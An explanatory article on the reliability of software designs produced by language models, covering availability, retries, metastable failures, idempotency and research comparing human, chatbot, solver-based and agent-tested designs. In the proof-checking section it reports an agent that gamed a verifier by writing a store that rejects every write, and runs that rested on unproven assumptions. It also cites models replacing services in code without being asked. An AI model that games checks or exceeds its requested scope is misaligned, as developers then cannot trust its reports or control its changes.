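# Reliability of AI-generated software designs: scalability, availability and failure handling

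## What makes a software design reliable, and how a good-looking one fails

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good deal of software. They also decide how the software is structured, such as which programs it needs, where it keeps its data and what happens when a machine stops. This structure is the software's architecture, and a generated design is an architecture that comes mainly from a language model. It may be a document with diagrams, but often it exists only in the code, because a coding agent (a language model that edits files, runs programs and revises its work in a loop) settled on a structure while getting the program to run.

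AI-generated designs tend to read well, and programs built from them often pass ordinary tests. It is harder to establish how well they work when thousands of customers arrive at once or a machine fails halfway through a payment, and engineers disagree about this. Some see models as assistants to a human architect. Others expect models to produce dependable systems as long as automated tools check the work. Still others think the engineering process matters more than whether a person or a model wrote the design.

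These failures are older than language models. Most of what engineers know about them comes from incident reports, experiments and simulations involving systems that people designed, and much of the rest can be worked out with arithmetic.

### Load, speed and failure

A server is a program that waits for requests from other programs and answers them. When a customer presses "buy", the phone sends a request to the shop's server, which usually sends several requests to other programs before it replies. Engineers call the server and these other programs services, and the one that keeps the records is the database.

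A system's architecture is the choice of its parts, what each part does and how they communicate. Two architectures can offer customers the same functions but differ in whether they meet the system's quality requirements, which specify how well it must work. For example, accepting card payments is a function, while "99% of payments finish within one second during the Christmas sale" is a quality requirement. This requirement is useful because somebody can check whether the system meets it.

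Load is how many requests arrive per second and how many the system must serve at once. Throughput is the number of requests it completes per second. Throughput keeps up with load until the system reaches its limit, then may level off or fall. Latency is the time one request takes. Because an average hides the slow cases, engineers report tail latency, usually the p99, which is the latency that 99% of requests do not exceed. Slow responses become more likely when a request depends on several services. If an order passes through five services and each is independently slow 1% of the time, about 4.9% of orders encounter at least one slow service.

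Scalability is the ability to keep meeting requirements as load or data grows, given more resources. A design that can't handle its load on one machine but can on ten is scalable. If all ten machines have to wait for the same database, the design scales only until that database reaches its capacity.

Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a system works correctly. The AWS guide *Availability* converts common targets into yearly downtime: 99% allows 3 days and 15 hours, 99.9% allows 8 hours 45 minutes, 99.99% allows 52 minutes, and 99.999% allows 5 minutes. Counting requests instead of hours can give a different figure for the same system, since an outage during a sale affects far more orders than one at four in the morning. Availability depends on both how often a system fails and how quickly it is repaired. A part that runs 150 days between failures and takes an hour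 to fix is available 99.97% of the time, and halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the time between failures.

Failure handling is what a system does when a part is slow, gives wrong results or is unavailable. The two most important tools here are the timeout, which is the longest a caller will wait for an answer, and the retry, which is the same request sent again. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that systems use timeouts because a waiting caller holds on to memory and network connections, and the server runs out of them if enough callers wait long enough.

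### An order service that reads well

Take an online shop, invented for illustration, whose owner asks a language model for a design that will survive a big sale. The answer includes this paragraph:

> The order platform uses a scalable microservice architecture. A gateway spreads traffic over the order service, which works with independent inventory and payment services. A pool of database connections keeps queries fast, and automatic retries at every layer provide high availability.

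Microservices are small separate programs that each do one job. In this shop, the gateway receives an order and passes it to the order service. The order service first calls the inventory service, which reserves the item in the database. It then calls the payment service, which charges the card. Finally, the order service saves the order, and the customer gets a confirmation. The shop expects 200 orders a second at the height of the sale.

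The paragraph describes standard practices, and none of its statements is plainly wrong, which is one reason a reader can miss what it leaves out. The problems appear when someone puts numbers on those practices.

### Five parts that must all work

An order goes through only if the gateway, the order service, the inventory service, the payment service and the database are all working. AWS calls a part like this a hard dependency: when it stops, whatever relies on it stops too. The availabilities of hard dependencies multiply. If each of the five parts reaches a respectable 99.9%, the shop as a whole gets

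0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

or 99.5%. A year has 8,760 hours, so customers cannot order for about 44 of them, against roughly 9 for any single part. The multiplication assumes that the parts fail independently, though not much hangs on that. Even if no two outages ever overlapped, the total would be 43.8 hours. It drops well below that only if the parts tend to fail together.

To reach 99.9% overall, each part would need about 99.98%, which is less than two hours of downtime a year. Google's engineers use a stricter rule of thumb, which *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) calls the "rule of the extra 9". A service that aims for 99.99% should rely only on parts that offer 99.999%. In the paper's worked example, a 99.99% target allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, and five critical dependencies at 99.999% use up 26 of them. The other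 27 have to cover the service's own faults. With one full outage and three partial ones a year, that leaves about 17 minutes for each. Detecting the problem takes two minutes and getting an engineer to look at it takes five, which leaves the engineer ten minutes to stop the damage.

Running copies of each part reduces downtime. Two independent copies of a 99.9% part give 99.9999% availability in theory, because both must be down at the same moment for the part to be unavailable. Duplicating all five parts would then cut the shop's downtime to under three minutes a year. But Treynor and colleagues point out that real failures are always correlated to some degree, since one network fault can take out many copies at once. Three copies of a 99.9% data store would reach nine 9s in theory, but in practice they fall far short of that, though they still do much better than one copy. Two copies of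 the inventory service are also not independent if they share a database or receive the same faulty update.

Krasnovsky and Zorkin (2025), in *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation*, measured the effect of replication in a running test application that imitates a social network with a dozen services. They shut down 30% of the running service copies at random and counted how many user requests still succeeded. With one copy of each service, 18.6% of requests succeeded. Running three copies of five of the services, ten extra copies in all, raised the figure only to 30.5%. The service that stores posts still had a single copy, and every kind of request in the experiment needed it. Replication in a design document is therefore weak evidence of reliability until the reader knows which components still have only one copy.

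Another option is to make a part less critical. The shop could accept orders while the inventory service is down and check the stock afterwards. It would then sometimes have to apologise to a customer for a sold-out item. Whether that is better than turning customers away is a business decision, and the owner's request to the model didn't include the information needed to make it.

### A connection pool with plenty to spare

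A program sends queries to a database over a connection, which carries one query at a time. Opening a connection is slow, so a program usually keeps a fixed number open in a pool and reuses them. The shop's pool holds 50 connections.

Little's law answers this. It relates the average number of items in any system to how fast they arrive and how long each stays:

L = λW

where L is the average number present, λ (lambda) the average arrival rate and W the average time each item spends inside. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, the first of whom gave the law its name, apply it to a maternity ward. Five mothers arrive a day and stay 2.5 days on average, so on average they occupy 12.5 beds. The result needs no information about the order of service or the pattern of arrivals, only that conditions stay steady.

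The same calculation works for database connections as for beds. If 200 requests arrive each second and each holds a connection for 0.05 seconds, an average of 10 connections are busy. Fifty connections could serve 1,000 requests a second, five times the expected load, so a reviewer who checked the arithmetic would have good reason to be satisfied.

When the sale begins, the database slows down because many people are buying the same discounted product. Every purchase has to change the same stock figure, and the database allows only one change at a time. Suppose each request now holds its connection for 2 seconds. The same 200 requests a second would need 400 connections, but the pool still has 50, so it serves 50 / 2 = 25 requests a second. The queue grows by 175 requests a second and reaches 10,500 after one minute. Nothing has crashed, and the order service may be using hardly any of its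 processor capacity.

Adding more copies of the order service would not help, although that is what "scalable" usually means in a description like this one. All the copies would queue for the same stock figure. A larger pool would not help much either, because it would move the queue from the pool into the database.

This can happen even when only some requests are slow. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, gives the example of a system with 1,000 threads, each of which can handle one request at a time. At 1,000 requests a second, each taking 0.1 seconds, 100 threads are busy. If 5% of requests then hang until a 100-second timeout, those 50 requests a second would occupy 5,000 threads. The system has only 1,000, so it completes about 20% of its requests, and a fault that affected 5% of requests causes about 80% to fail.

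Little's law deals in averages, so it cannot size a system for its peaks. Little and Graves add that a real ward needs more than 13 beds. The law is also difficult to use on software because the quantities in the formula influence one another, as Brooker (2018) explains in *Telling Stories About Little's Law*, drawing on experience as an engineer at Amazon Web Services. When more requests are in progress, each takes longer, so callers time out and send their requests again, which raises the arrival rate. Brooker describes a midnight flash sale in which database contention causes 10% of calls to time out, a bug in the retry code raises traffic to ten times normal, and the extra traffic makes the contention worse.

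### Retries and the overload that stays

"Automatic retries at every layer" sounds like three layers of protection. In the shop, the gateway makes up to three attempts to reach the order service. For each of those, the order service makes up to three attempts at the inventory service, and for each of those the inventory service tries the database up to three times. One press of the "buy" button can therefore produce

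3 × 3 × 3 = 27

calls on the database. Google gives a similar case with four attempts at each of three layers, which makes 64, and the Amazon Builders' Library one with three attempts at each of five layers, which makes 243.

These are worst cases. If each database call fails independently with probability p, the average number of calls per order is (1 − p²⁷) / (1 − p). When 10% of calls fail, the average is 1.1, and the retries work as intended, turning small random faults into successes with few extra calls. The average rises to 2 when 50% of calls fail, more than 9 at 90%, and the full 27 when every call fails. The multiplier is therefore small while the database is healthy and largest when the database is least able to handle the extra load.

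This can lead to an overload that outlasts its cause. Suppose the shop's database recovers completely after one bad minute, with 10,500 requests in the queue. It again answers 1,000 requests a second against 200 new orders, which would clear the backlog in about 13 seconds if nobody retried. But a request that joins the back of the queue has to wait 10.5 seconds. If callers stop waiting after one second, and nothing removes their abandoned requests from the queue, every answer arrives too late to be of use. The callers count each one as a failure and try again. As each order approaches its maximum of 27 calls, the load rises towards 5,400 calls a second. The database can answer only 1,000, so the queue never empties and hardly anyone can buy anything, even though the database is working at full capacity.

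Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. It requires a system that handles its normal load but has little spare capacity, a trigger that temporarily overloads it, and a sustaining effect, here the retries, that keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from hundreds of public incident reports. It attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failure. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 cases. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, though one lasted over three days, and in most cases engineers had to turn traffic away before the system could recover. Companies mainly publish reports about their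 most severe outages, and some of the reports were vague, so the researchers had to use their judgement. The count is therefore good evidence that metastable failure recurs among severe outages, but weak evidence of how often it happens overall.

The newest account, *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), explains why the problem is so hard to find in a design. It simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step, with clients that send 30 and retry after four steps without an answer. The system recovered after a short surge, but after a longer one the backlog grew without limit, even though the clients had gone back to sending 30. The server was spending its capacity on retries of requests it had already answered. The server and the retry rule are each sound alone, and the fault appears only when they are combined, so someone who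 inspects the parts of a design one at a time can miss it.

In the same simulation, longer and longer pauses between retries (exponential backoff) eliminated the failure but reduced speed. Serving new requests before retries also eliminated it, without the slowdown. *Resilient Microservices* (Mohammad, 2025), a review of 26 studies, includes a small simulation at the shop's rate of 200 requests a second, in which a service that others depend on slows from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. With backoff alone, 17% of requests failed because the callers all retried at the same moments. Adding a random delay (jitter) cut that to 6%. A limit on retries combined with a circuit breaker, which stops all calls for a while after repeated errors, brought it to 3%. The simulation covered only one minute of traffic, so it is weak evidence for the exact percentages. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that circuit breakers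 are difficult to test and can slow recovery, and recommends giving each caller a limited allowance of retries instead. It also recommends retrying at a single layer for most calls, which would reduce the shop's 27 calls to 3.

### The customer who pays twice

The shop's design can charge a customer's card twice, which is worse than reserving stock twice. The order service sends the charge and the payment service takes the money, but the reply gets lost or arrives after the timeout. The order service sees the same timeout as it would if the charge had never happened, so it retries, and the customer pays again. The Amazon Builders' Library makes the general point that a timeout does not mean the request had no effect.

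Good tuning makes this rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Amazon accepts a small share of false timeouts, for example 0.1%, in which the call would have succeeded had the caller waited longer. At 200 orders a second, 0.1% is one false timeout every five seconds. If each leads to a successful retry, the sale produces 720 double charges an hour.

The remedy is to make the payment call idempotent, so that it has the same effect whether done once or several times. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes the usual method. The caller attaches a unique token to the request and repeats it on every retry. If the service has already completed a request with that token, it returns the original answer and does nothing else. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, accepts these tokens, called idempotency keys, on requests that process card payments. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP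 Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) is a draft of a common web standard for them.

A design can include the word "idempotent" and still charge a customer twice if the token is created in the wrong place. Suppose the order service creates a new token each time the gateway calls it. The order service can then safely retry its own calls to the payment service, but if the gateway retries, the order service creates another token and the payment service treats the request as a second purchase. To prevent this, the token must be created with the customer's order and passed unchanged through every layer.

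Database transactions protect only part of an order from a crash. A transaction is a group of writes that the database saves completely or not at all. If the shop reduces the stock and records the order in one transaction, a crash cannot leave it with one change and not the other. But the card charge happens outside the database, and no transaction can reverse it. If the order service crashes after the charge and before it saves the order, the shop has the money and no record of what the customer bought. A crash-safe design, one that leaves correct data when killed at any point and run again, must be able to find such a payment afterwards and either finish the order or refund it.

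Mohammad finds two common patterns for work that crosses such a boundary. In a saga, each step has its own transaction and a matching step that undoes it, such as a refund. With an outbox, a service saves its data and the outgoing message in the same transaction, and a separate process sends the message later. That process may send the message twice, so this pattern needs idempotency as well, and the receiver has to recognise duplicates.

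### One customer, one order

A functional test checks what a system does. The invented shop passes a test in which a tester or script puts an item in the basket, pays, and confirms that the order exists and that the card was charged once.

All five parts are up together 99.5% of the time, so a test at a random moment succeeds 199 times out of 200. Repeating the test all afternoon reveals little more, because downtime comes in stretches of minutes or hours and most afternoons contain none.

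A single customer who waits for each reply never has more than one request in progress, so they use only one of the 50 connections. Because nobody else is changing the same stock figure, the database answers in 0.05 seconds. Brooker (2023) calls this a closed system, in which each client waits for an answer before sending another request, so a slow server automatically receives less work. A sale is much closer to an open system, in which requests keep arriving however slow the server has become. In Brooker's simulation of an open system, even sending just one extra request whenever a reply took more than 15 milliseconds made the queue grow without bound.

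The retry code hardly runs during the test, because the first call succeeds at every layer and the database receives one call instead of 27. The double charge happens only when a reply is lost after the money has moved. At a rate of one in a thousand, a single test order will almost certainly not trigger it. If the tester uses a stand-in for the payment service that always answers at once, no number of orders will.

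To expose these flaws, testers have to create the conditions that cause them. Google advises engineers to load each component until it breaks, then check whether it recovers when the load returns to normal, which would reveal a metastable failure. Exposing the double charge requires fault injection, which means causing the failure on purpose. The tester lets the payment go through, discards the reply, and counts the charges on the card.

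## The view that language models are assistants, not architects

Some engineers think a language model should help a human architect but not replace one. A tester can count the charges on a card and get a definite answer, but they think most design decisions can't be checked this way. They don't dispute that models write good code. Maganti, in *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, calls AI "an incredible force multiplier for implementation" but also "a dangerous substitute for design".

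### Where the tests run out

Lalit Maganti, a software engineer, spent about 250 hours over three months building syntaqlite, a set of tools for checking and formatting queries to the SQLite database. For the first month, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made almost all the design decisions and wrote all the code. The code worked and had more than 500 tests, but it had no clear structure, Maganti didn't understand large parts of it, and several times a new test case showed that a component's design was completely wrong. Maganti threw everything away and started again, this time making every decision and reviewing every change.

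Maganti's explanation is that a programmer can check on the spot whether a small piece of code compiles, passes its tests and does what was requested, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Design has no comparable check. No test measures whether programmers will find a library's commands pleasant to use, for example, and Maganti spent several days repairing the ones the agent had produced. Maganti adds that "you can't get good global behaviour by stitching together locally correct components".

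The invented online shop supports that last point, because each layer's retry rule works as written, yet together the rules can turn one order into 27 database calls. But the claim that design has no checkable answers is weaker for reliability than for ease of use. Engineers can check whether 99% of payments finish within a second at 200 orders a second, and whether a lost reply leads to a second charge, if somebody states the requirements and creates the conditions to test them. They cannot test whether the shop should accept orders while its inventory service is down, because that depends on how many apologies to customers the owner considers too many. The rival view, that models can design dependable systems when machines check the work, depends on how many design decisions engineers can turn into tests.

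Maganti's account covers one developer and one project, and tools of this kind don't have to serve thousands of customers at once. It is good evidence that an agent can write software that passes hundreds of tests despite an incoherent design, but it provides little evidence of how such software handles load or failure.

### Familiar choices

Models also favour what is common. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which a person built applications by prompting alone, with no manual coding or advice on architecture. The models did far better with a few dominant frameworks (ready-made foundations for applications). With rarer combinations, such as Svelte and FastAPI, many tasks took more than five attempts or never succeeded. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) summarises several studies of such preferences, including one in which models favoured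 particular cloud providers and sometimes replaced services in existing code without being asked. *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that when Anthropic's model Claude Fable names a tool, it picks Stripe for payments and GitHub Actions for automated builds 100% of the time.

Familiar choices are often good, and should worry an architect only when a model sticks to them although the requirements call for something else. Maganti wanted standard code in most of syntaqlite, and found the model's "instinct to normalize" harmful only in the few parts where the project's value came from doing something unusual. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents followed the norms of each programming language and that the new libraries they added were mostly for testing and tooling, a pattern it describes as risk-conscious. Fable's favourites also changed with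 the surrounding technology in 13 of 20 categories.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured how readily coding agents abandon such defaults to match existing code. In 5,625 trials, four agents extended existing programs where two ways of writing the code would both work, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. With no relevant examples in the code, all four agents preferred the same option in each of six pairs. When the existing code consistently used the other option, they copied it in 359 of 360 trials. Agents given a written rule that took priority over the existing code departed from it in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 for those given a code example and none for those given no guidance.

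One sentence can therefore override a habit, but only if somebody knows to write it. These choices were also much smaller than deciding where to keep data or how often to retry. Agents that copy the surrounding code this faithfully would probably also copy a bad retry rule.

### What nobody wrote down

The third argument is that models lack facts they need. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a crash in Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code. A user asked Claude for a fix. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself, which can exhaust a Python program's memory, and rewrote the function. The crash stopped, but the tool no longer produced results. The original function had been safe, because its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in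 capitalisation, on a Mac that treated the two names as the same. The article compares models to a person on their first day with some code, "with no context about why things are the way they are".

Goedecke, in *You can't design software you don't work on*, makes a similar argument about people. In a large existing system, the details of the code rule out most options, so knowing those details matters much more than general principles, and engineers often have to ignore architects who don't work on the code. Goedecke accepts that general advice is useful for brand-new systems. Models could still contribute a good deal there, since a new order service has no old code to misunderstand. Even then, only the owner may know how large the sale will be or who can repair the system at night.

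Architects give similar reasons. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers. The group strongly agreed that models should prepare options and people should make the architectural decisions, because a model lacks information about the team's skills and the company's goals and constraints. The paper adds that architecture is harder to validate than code. All the participants came to the same conference, and 12 of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire held academic jobs. The discussion is evidence of what informed people believe, but it did not test what models can do.

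Working habits fit this view, though they are changing. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who tended to delegate work they could easily check and keep design decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. Many called this boundary a "moving target", and design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of their Claude Code use in six months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 later sessions, in which people still made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Neither study shows that people's designs were better than Claude's would have been.

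*Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) adds an argument that would still apply if models improved. Maintenance, reliability, security and scalability make up most of the cost of software in production, and where mistakes can cause financial loss or deaths, someone must be accountable for them. Nobody can punish an AI, and people cannot take responsibility for something they don't understand. This is a strong reason for a person to understand and approve a design, but a weaker reason for a person to create it.

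### Eleven components, described twice

In *Assistants, Not Architects*, Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026) tested the view more directly. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to describe 11 software components commonly used to run microservices and 5 pieces of data-centre hardware. The model had to list what each item is good for, what it requires and what it can't work with, and give references for its statements. The researchers then compared each list with one written by a human expert, but didn't run any of the software or hardware.

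For hardware, they found every statement correct. For software, the model gave 11 properties that matched the expert's, 20 that were wrong and 14 that were correct but not on the expert's list. It missed 22 that the expert had included. The paper reports a failure rate of 43% but gives no formula. The figure is probably the share of the model's 45 statements that were wrong, with a small error, since 20 out of 45 is 44%. That share does not count omissions, although the model found at most a third of the expert's properties.

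The results varied widely between components. All five statements about Docker and Docker Swarm, two widely used programs for running packaged software, were correct, and nothing was missing. For CRI-O, which does a similar job to Docker, the model matched none of the expert's properties and gave four wrong ones. It also ruled out using Docker with Linkerd, a program that manages traffic between services, because of an obscure conflict between two particular versions. An architect who accepted this restriction would discard a workable design.

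Sahu and colleagues traced the errors to poor or partial sources. Hardware makers publish specification sheets, but knowledge about how software products fit together is scattered across blogs, forums and social media, and much of it is incomplete or out of date.

The 14 correct extras show that the expert's list was also incomplete. The comparison treats the expert as right wherever the two disagree, so any mistake by the expert would count against the model. The exact percentage deserves little weight because it is based on one expert and only 45 statements about software. The contrast with hardware and the size of the gap are more convincing. Trail of Bits counted Gemini 3 Pro among the leading models in December 2025, and newer models may well do better.

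### Kepler: rules first, then a solver

The researchers instead propose Kepler, a program that searches for designs using rules that experts have checked. For each product, an expert records which role it fills, what it requires and what it conflicts with. Experts also rank the products in a role, for example by speed or ease of deployment. The architect describes the application and the available hardware, and ranks the objectives by priority.

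Kepler translates all of this into logical statements and passes them to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of statements can all be true at once. Among the combinations that satisfy every rule, Z3 looks for those that do best on the first objective, then uses the second objective to choose among them, and so on.

One of the paper's examples is a network for training AI models. RDMA, which lets one machine read another's memory directly, ranks well for speed. PacketSpray ranks highest for spreading traffic. It sends the pieces of a message along different paths, so they can arrive out of order, and the receiving network card needs memory to sort them. The relevant rules are:

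- RDMA requires every server's network card to support RDMA.
- PacketSpray requires every card to have a sorting buffer larger than 20 units.
- Every available card either lacks RDMA or has a buffer of 20 units or less.

The rules are harmless individually but together prevent the two products from being used in the same design. A reader could study either product's description without learning of this conflict. Kepler resolves it by keeping RDMA and replacing PacketSpray with the next-best option, and it lists the rules that forced the change. People who hold the assistant view have this kind of problem in mind when they say a design must fit constraints that no single document states together.

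One change can also require others throughout a design. When the architect in the example prioritized ease of deployment for one networking component, Kepler had to change the monitoring system and then drop RDMA because the only hardware with enough capacity didn't support it.

In this arrangement, language models collect facts from documents for an expert to check, turn the architect's questions into logic, and summarise the solver's explanations.

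Kepler's rules are deliberately shallow. Kepler takes the network layout as given, cannot work out whether an application would run better on more machines, and treats tail latency as a ranking instead of a number. It could warn the shop's owner that two products don't work together, but not that 50 database connections will run out when the database slows down. Experts also have to write the rules and keep them current. The researchers had encoded just over fifty systems.

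### A hotel booking system

Sahu and colleagues then gave Kepler, ChatGPT and Gemini the same design task, which was to choose the software that runs and connects the 18 microservices in Hotel Reservation, a test application. The two chatbots gave such similar answers that the paper reports only ChatGPT's.

The design has five roles to fill. A container runtime starts the packaged services on each machine. An orchestrator assigns services to machines, and an autoscaler adds copies when load rises. A service mesh manages the traffic between services, and an RPC library lets one service call another. The researchers first asked for a design that put ease of deployment ahead of latency, and then for one that put latency first.

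| Role | Kepler, ease first | ChatGPT, ease first | Kepler, latency first | ChatGPT, latency first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container runtime | containerd | Docker | containerd | Docker |
| Orchestrator | Kubernetes | Kubernetes and Knative | Kubernetes | Kubernetes |
| Autoscaler | Kubernetes HPA | Kubernetes and Knative | Kubernetes HPA | Kubernetes HPA |
| Service mesh | Linkerd | Istio with sidecars | Istio, ambient mode | Istio, ambient mode |
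| RPC library | gRPC | gRPC | gRPC | gRPC |

When ease was the top priority, ChatGPT largely repeated the application's documentation. The documentation recommends Docker, but Kubernetes has deprecated its direct Docker support, so using Docker now takes extra configuration. The documentation also mentions serverless computing, in which a platform starts services only when requests arrive. ChatGPT responded by assigning some services to Knative and others to Kubernetes, although nobody had asked for serverless computing and two platforms are harder to run than one.

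It also chose Istio, the documented service mesh, in its default mode, which places a small helper program called a sidecar next to every copy of every service and routes traffic through these sidecars. Ambient mode removes the sidecars and shares their work among fewer helpers.

When latency became the top priority, ChatGPT switched to ambient mode and dropped Knative, so its choices matched Kepler's except for Docker. The researchers call this tendency to keep Docker "stickiness". The example does show stickiness, but in only one of five roles after the priorities changed.

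To check the effect on speed, they ran Hotel Reservation on ten machines at 90 requests a second with three different service meshes. Tail latency (the 90th percentile) was similar for Linkerd and Istio in ambient mode, and higher for Istio with sidecars. Ambient mode also had a clearly lower median latency than Linkerd.

The experiment measured a running system, but its scope was narrow. The three configurations differed only in the service mesh, so the test did not measure the effect of Docker or of mixing Knative and Kubernetes. It also did not measure ease of deployment, which was the first priority in the design that ChatGPT got wrong. When the researchers asked for low latency, ChatGPT picked the mesh that performed best in their test. They tested at less than half the load the fictional shop expects, and they did not shut down a machine or increase the load until the system failed.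 The experiment supports the claim that the default choice of mesh was slow, but it does not show whether the rest of ChatGPT's design would keep working during a sale.

### Could the model have tried its own design?

Each chatbot design answered a single request, whereas a coding agent could look up current documentation, install the components and measure the result. Sahu and colleagues agree that further prompting improves designs, but say that the architect must then recognise the bad suggestions or find them through deployment and debugging. A single answer is also a small sample. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing only a prompt's wording produced structurally different systems for the same task. Better wording might have got a better design from ChatGPT, but an architect who relies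 on the model can't know in advance which wording will do so.

The researchers' main objection to agents that test their designs is that such tests are often too expensive or impossible. A useful test may need a detailed simulator or a real deployment, and an agent can't compare network cards or programmable switches it can't access. Testing many candidate designs multiplies the cost.

This reply is convincing for a company choosing data-centre hardware to buy, but much less so for microservices, where most of the documented mistakes occurred. The researchers ran the hotel application on ten machines with three service meshes. Installing Linkerd alongside Docker would have exposed the false ban, and a similar trial would have shown that sidecars were slower. The study did not include an agent that could run either test.

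## The view that models can design dependable systems when machines check the work

Other researchers have built agents that do run such tests. They argue that a model without good judgement of its own can still design a dependable system, as long as a machine can separate good designs from bad ones. A simulator, load test, fault injector or proof checker evaluates each candidate, and the model keeps revising until one passes, so a poor first answer does little harm.

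### Judging by simulator

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made this case for research on computer systems and named the approach AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS). A program asks models for many different solutions to a problem, runs each one, and shows the models the results so they can improve the solutions. The researchers think this suits performance problems because speed is easy to measure. They judge a new scheduling rule, for example, by timing it on a recorded stream of requests. The changed code is usually short enough for a person to read and rarely affects whether the system's results are correct.

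In one trial, the method produced an algorithm for spreading parts of an AI model over processors, and the algorithm ran five times faster than the best known one. In another, it produced a way of renting cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time, which saved about 30% more than an expert's method. Most trials took a few hours and cost at most tens of dollars.

In *Glia*, Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) compared models' first answers with what agents achieve by experimenting. The task was to decide which processor in a cluster should handle each request to a language model. Four OpenAI models, given a detailed prompt, wrote 100 programs, which were consistently worse than a human expert's. The researchers then used Glia, a group of agents that run experiments in a simulator. After about ten attempts with simple rules brought no real gain, the agents measured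 where the time went. The processors were dropping 26% of requests partway through and restarting them, and these requests took 48 seconds on average instead of 37. The bottleneck was memory, although everyone had first assumed it was uneven load. Glia's final rule cut the mean completion time to less than half that of a standard rule, and Glia took two hours to match a result that had taken the expert two weeks.

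Single answers, such as ChatGPT's design for the hotel booking system, are therefore weaker evidence against models. But both studies relied mostly on simulators and on problems where a bad design only makes the system slower. A customer gets an answer whichever processor handles the request, whereas a fast database design can still lose orders.

### Proofs, and what they leave open

Researchers use a proof checker to show that a system never loses data, which speed measurements can't show. This program verifies every step of a mathematical argument that the code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code must do.

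In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents write key-value stores, which are simple databases that look up values by name, along with proofs checked by a program called Rocq. Each store keeps copies of its data on several machines, and each of the seven specifications defines what users may see when they move between copies, such as always seeing their own earlier changes. The agents developed code and proof together in small steps and abandoned a design when they got stuck on its proof. They succeeded on all seven specifications, at an average of 6.9 hours and $106 each. The agents took 10 hours on one proof that had originally taken experts 9 to 12 months. Two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each succeeded on two of the seven with the same prompt and budget.

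Rocq only checks whether the proof establishes the stated theorem. In one run, an agent wrote a store that rejected every write, and Rocq accepted the proof because a store that never changes can't return inconsistent data. The researchers then wrote a script that checks for empty proofs and unproven assumptions. With the script, 20 of 21 runs ended in a genuine proof, compared with 7 of 21 without it. Of the other 14 runs without the script, 9 relied on unproven assumptions and 5 proved nothing of interest. The specifications also left out recovering from faults and adding machines, both of which a real store needs.

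A proof that answers are correct also does not cover how long they take. In *GenDB-V*, Lao and Trummer (2026) had agents write database engines and prove that every query returns a correct result. Engines tuned to one database were very slow in 79% of runs on databases that the agents built to expose weaknesses, and in 24% of runs on databases that the researchers made independently. The engines became the fastest of those compared, on both sets of databases, only after the agents revised the code and its proofs.

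Engines that had passed tests instead of proofs did worse on correctness. Bespoke OLAP also uses models to write database engines for particular queries. *SpecDB* (2026) gives Bespoke OLAP's reported speed as roughly 10 to 12 times that of DuckDB, a widely used database for data analysis. Lao and Trummer found wrong answers in Bespoke OLAP's code for 16 of 28 types of query. They also found a wrong answer in a version of Umbra, a database that people wrote.

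### Getting machines to agree

Consensus is a harder test of the view. Suppose the invented shop keeps its stock figures on five machines, so that a crash doesn't close the shop. Two customers order the last item at the same moment, and their orders reach different machines in different sequences. Some machines would sell the item to one customer and some to the other. A consensus protocol is a procedure for getting the machines to agree on one sequence of commands, even if some of them fail. If they all start with the same data and carry out the same commands in that sequence, their copies stay identical.

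Most protocols rely on majorities. To survive f crashes, a system needs 2f + 1 machines, and f + 1 of them must accept each command. With five machines, three must accept and two may crash. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, and that machine prevents the groups from reaching contradictory decisions. If two votes were enough, one pair could put the first customer's order at the top of the list while another pair put the second customer's there.

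Agreement takes time, especially when the machines are on different continents. In Paxos, the classic protocol, a request takes four message delays: from the customer to a leader, from the leader to the other machines, back to the leader and then back to the customer. Researchers have spent decades looking for shortcuts, and many of the published ones have turned out to be unsafe.

*The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Swiss university EPFL, applies agents to this problem. The simulator method doesn't suit it well, because the easiest way to make a protocol faster is to wait for fewer votes or skip a step, which breaks the agreement. A search that rewards only speed therefore drifts towards incorrect protocols. Tests may miss the error, since it can depend on a rare order of messages and crashes. Each candidate also takes minutes or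 hours to evaluate, so an agent can't try thousands of them.

### Twenty rounds without special tools

The researchers first tried Codex with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model and no special help. Codex started from the code of SwiftPaxos, a fast published protocol, and had 20 rounds to find something faster. Nearly all the improvement came in the first two rounds, mainly from well-known optimizations. At 20,000 requests a second, the best candidate averaged 180 milliseconds per request, with a 99th-percentile latency of 290 milliseconds, compared with 196 and 298 for SwiftPaxos.

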